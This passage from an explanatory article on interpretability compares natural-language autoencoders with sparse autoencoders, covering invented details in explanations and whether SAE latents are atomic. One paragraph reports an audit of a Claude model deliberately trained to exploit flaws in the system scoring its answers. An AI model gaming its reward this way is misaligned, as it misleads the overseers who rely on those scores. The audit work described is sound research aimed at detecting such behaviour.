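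Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that better reconstruction made NLA explanations more informative. They trained NLAs on three Claude models and tested whether the explanations revealed facts that the activations should contain, such as a user's occupation. Performance improved with FVE for all three models, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%. The explanations also didn't seem to contain a hidden code, because rewording them, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered FVE only a little.

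But the explanations' writing got steadily worse during training. They also contained many false statements about the text the model was reading, and the rate stayed roughly the same as FVE rose. One explanation named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a Korean chronicle, when the text was about Korean historical records but didn't mention that source. Statements were more often true when they were about the general subject rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several tokens.

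Deleting true statements harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Among false statements, deleting those related to the subject did more harm than deleting unrelated ones. The wrong chronicle probably still helps the second model by pointing it toward Korean history. Judging explanations by reconstruction therefore discourages ones that are wrong about everything, but not invented details that are nearly right. The differences were also too noisy for researchers to use the second model to check individual statements.

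Another risk, which SAEs largely avoid, is that the model writing the explanation can add its own inferences from an activation, which readers may mistake for thoughts of the model under study. Researchers can easily catch false statements about the input by checking the text, but they have no such check for statements about what the model is thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading explanations for their themes and testing the resulting ideas by other methods.

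Used this way, NLAs helped researchers investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. The explanations suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

The paper also describes an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had secretly trained to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers. An AI agent with access to an NLA could find the cause without seeing any training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. The NLA had an advantage in this comparison because it started as a copy of the audited model and so already contained some of what that model had learned.

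### Whether there is one right dictionary

If a model had one correct set of features, these approaches might eventually converge on it. Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning its features can't be divided into simpler ones. Their stitching experiments showed that narrower SAEs are incomplete, and they then tested whether the latents of wider SAEs are atomic.

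The researchers trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on activations. It had 2,304 latents and described each of 49,152 directions with about four of them. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The parts of the rugby direction included sport, Ireland and words starting with R. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

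The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width. When Leask and colleagues replaced each part with its closest match from a smaller SAE and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction became only slightly worse. They conclude that many latents in wide SAEs are combinations of latents that narrower SAEs learn separately. If so, making an SAE wider would add missing concepts and combine existing ones, and no width would give a complete set of atomic latents.

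The evidence that latents aren't atomic is suggestive but incomplete. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so much of what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists may lie in the remainder. The fact that latents share parts also doesn't prove that the model builds one concept from others. The model might have a separate feature for Einstein whose direction happens to resemble those of related concepts. The study covered two language models and no very large SAEs. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They recommend trying several widths for each task, but they have no method for predicting which will work best.

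### Facts and purposes

Experiments could settle part of the disagreement. Researchers have good reason to put fidelity first if they believe the unexplained variance contains important features, but not if they believe it is mostly noise. They also disagree about how much SAEs mix features at commonly used L0 values. If severe mixing is common at those values, better reconstruction there is poor evidence of a better dictionary, whatever the SAE is for.

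Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts, because people use SAEs for different purposes. A person tracing a circuit needs reconstructions that preserve the model's behaviour and may accept latents that take some work to interpret. Someone looking for unexpected behaviour needs explanations that are quick to read, and can tolerate invented details if they can check them another way. Invented details would be a serious problem in an automatic monitor that nobody checks. Two people could agree on every SAEBench result and still choose differently between BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, because one needs accurate reconstruction and the other needs a general latent that doesn't miss cases.

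How much the weighting of the criteria should depend on an SAE's purpose is also partly a factual question. If language models have canonical features, a dictionary of those features would presumably serve most purposes, and the trade-offs between the criteria would reflect the limits of current SAEs. If Leask and colleagues are right to doubt that such features exist, people would still have to decide how finely to divide a model's concepts even with a perfect training method, and the best choice would vary by task.
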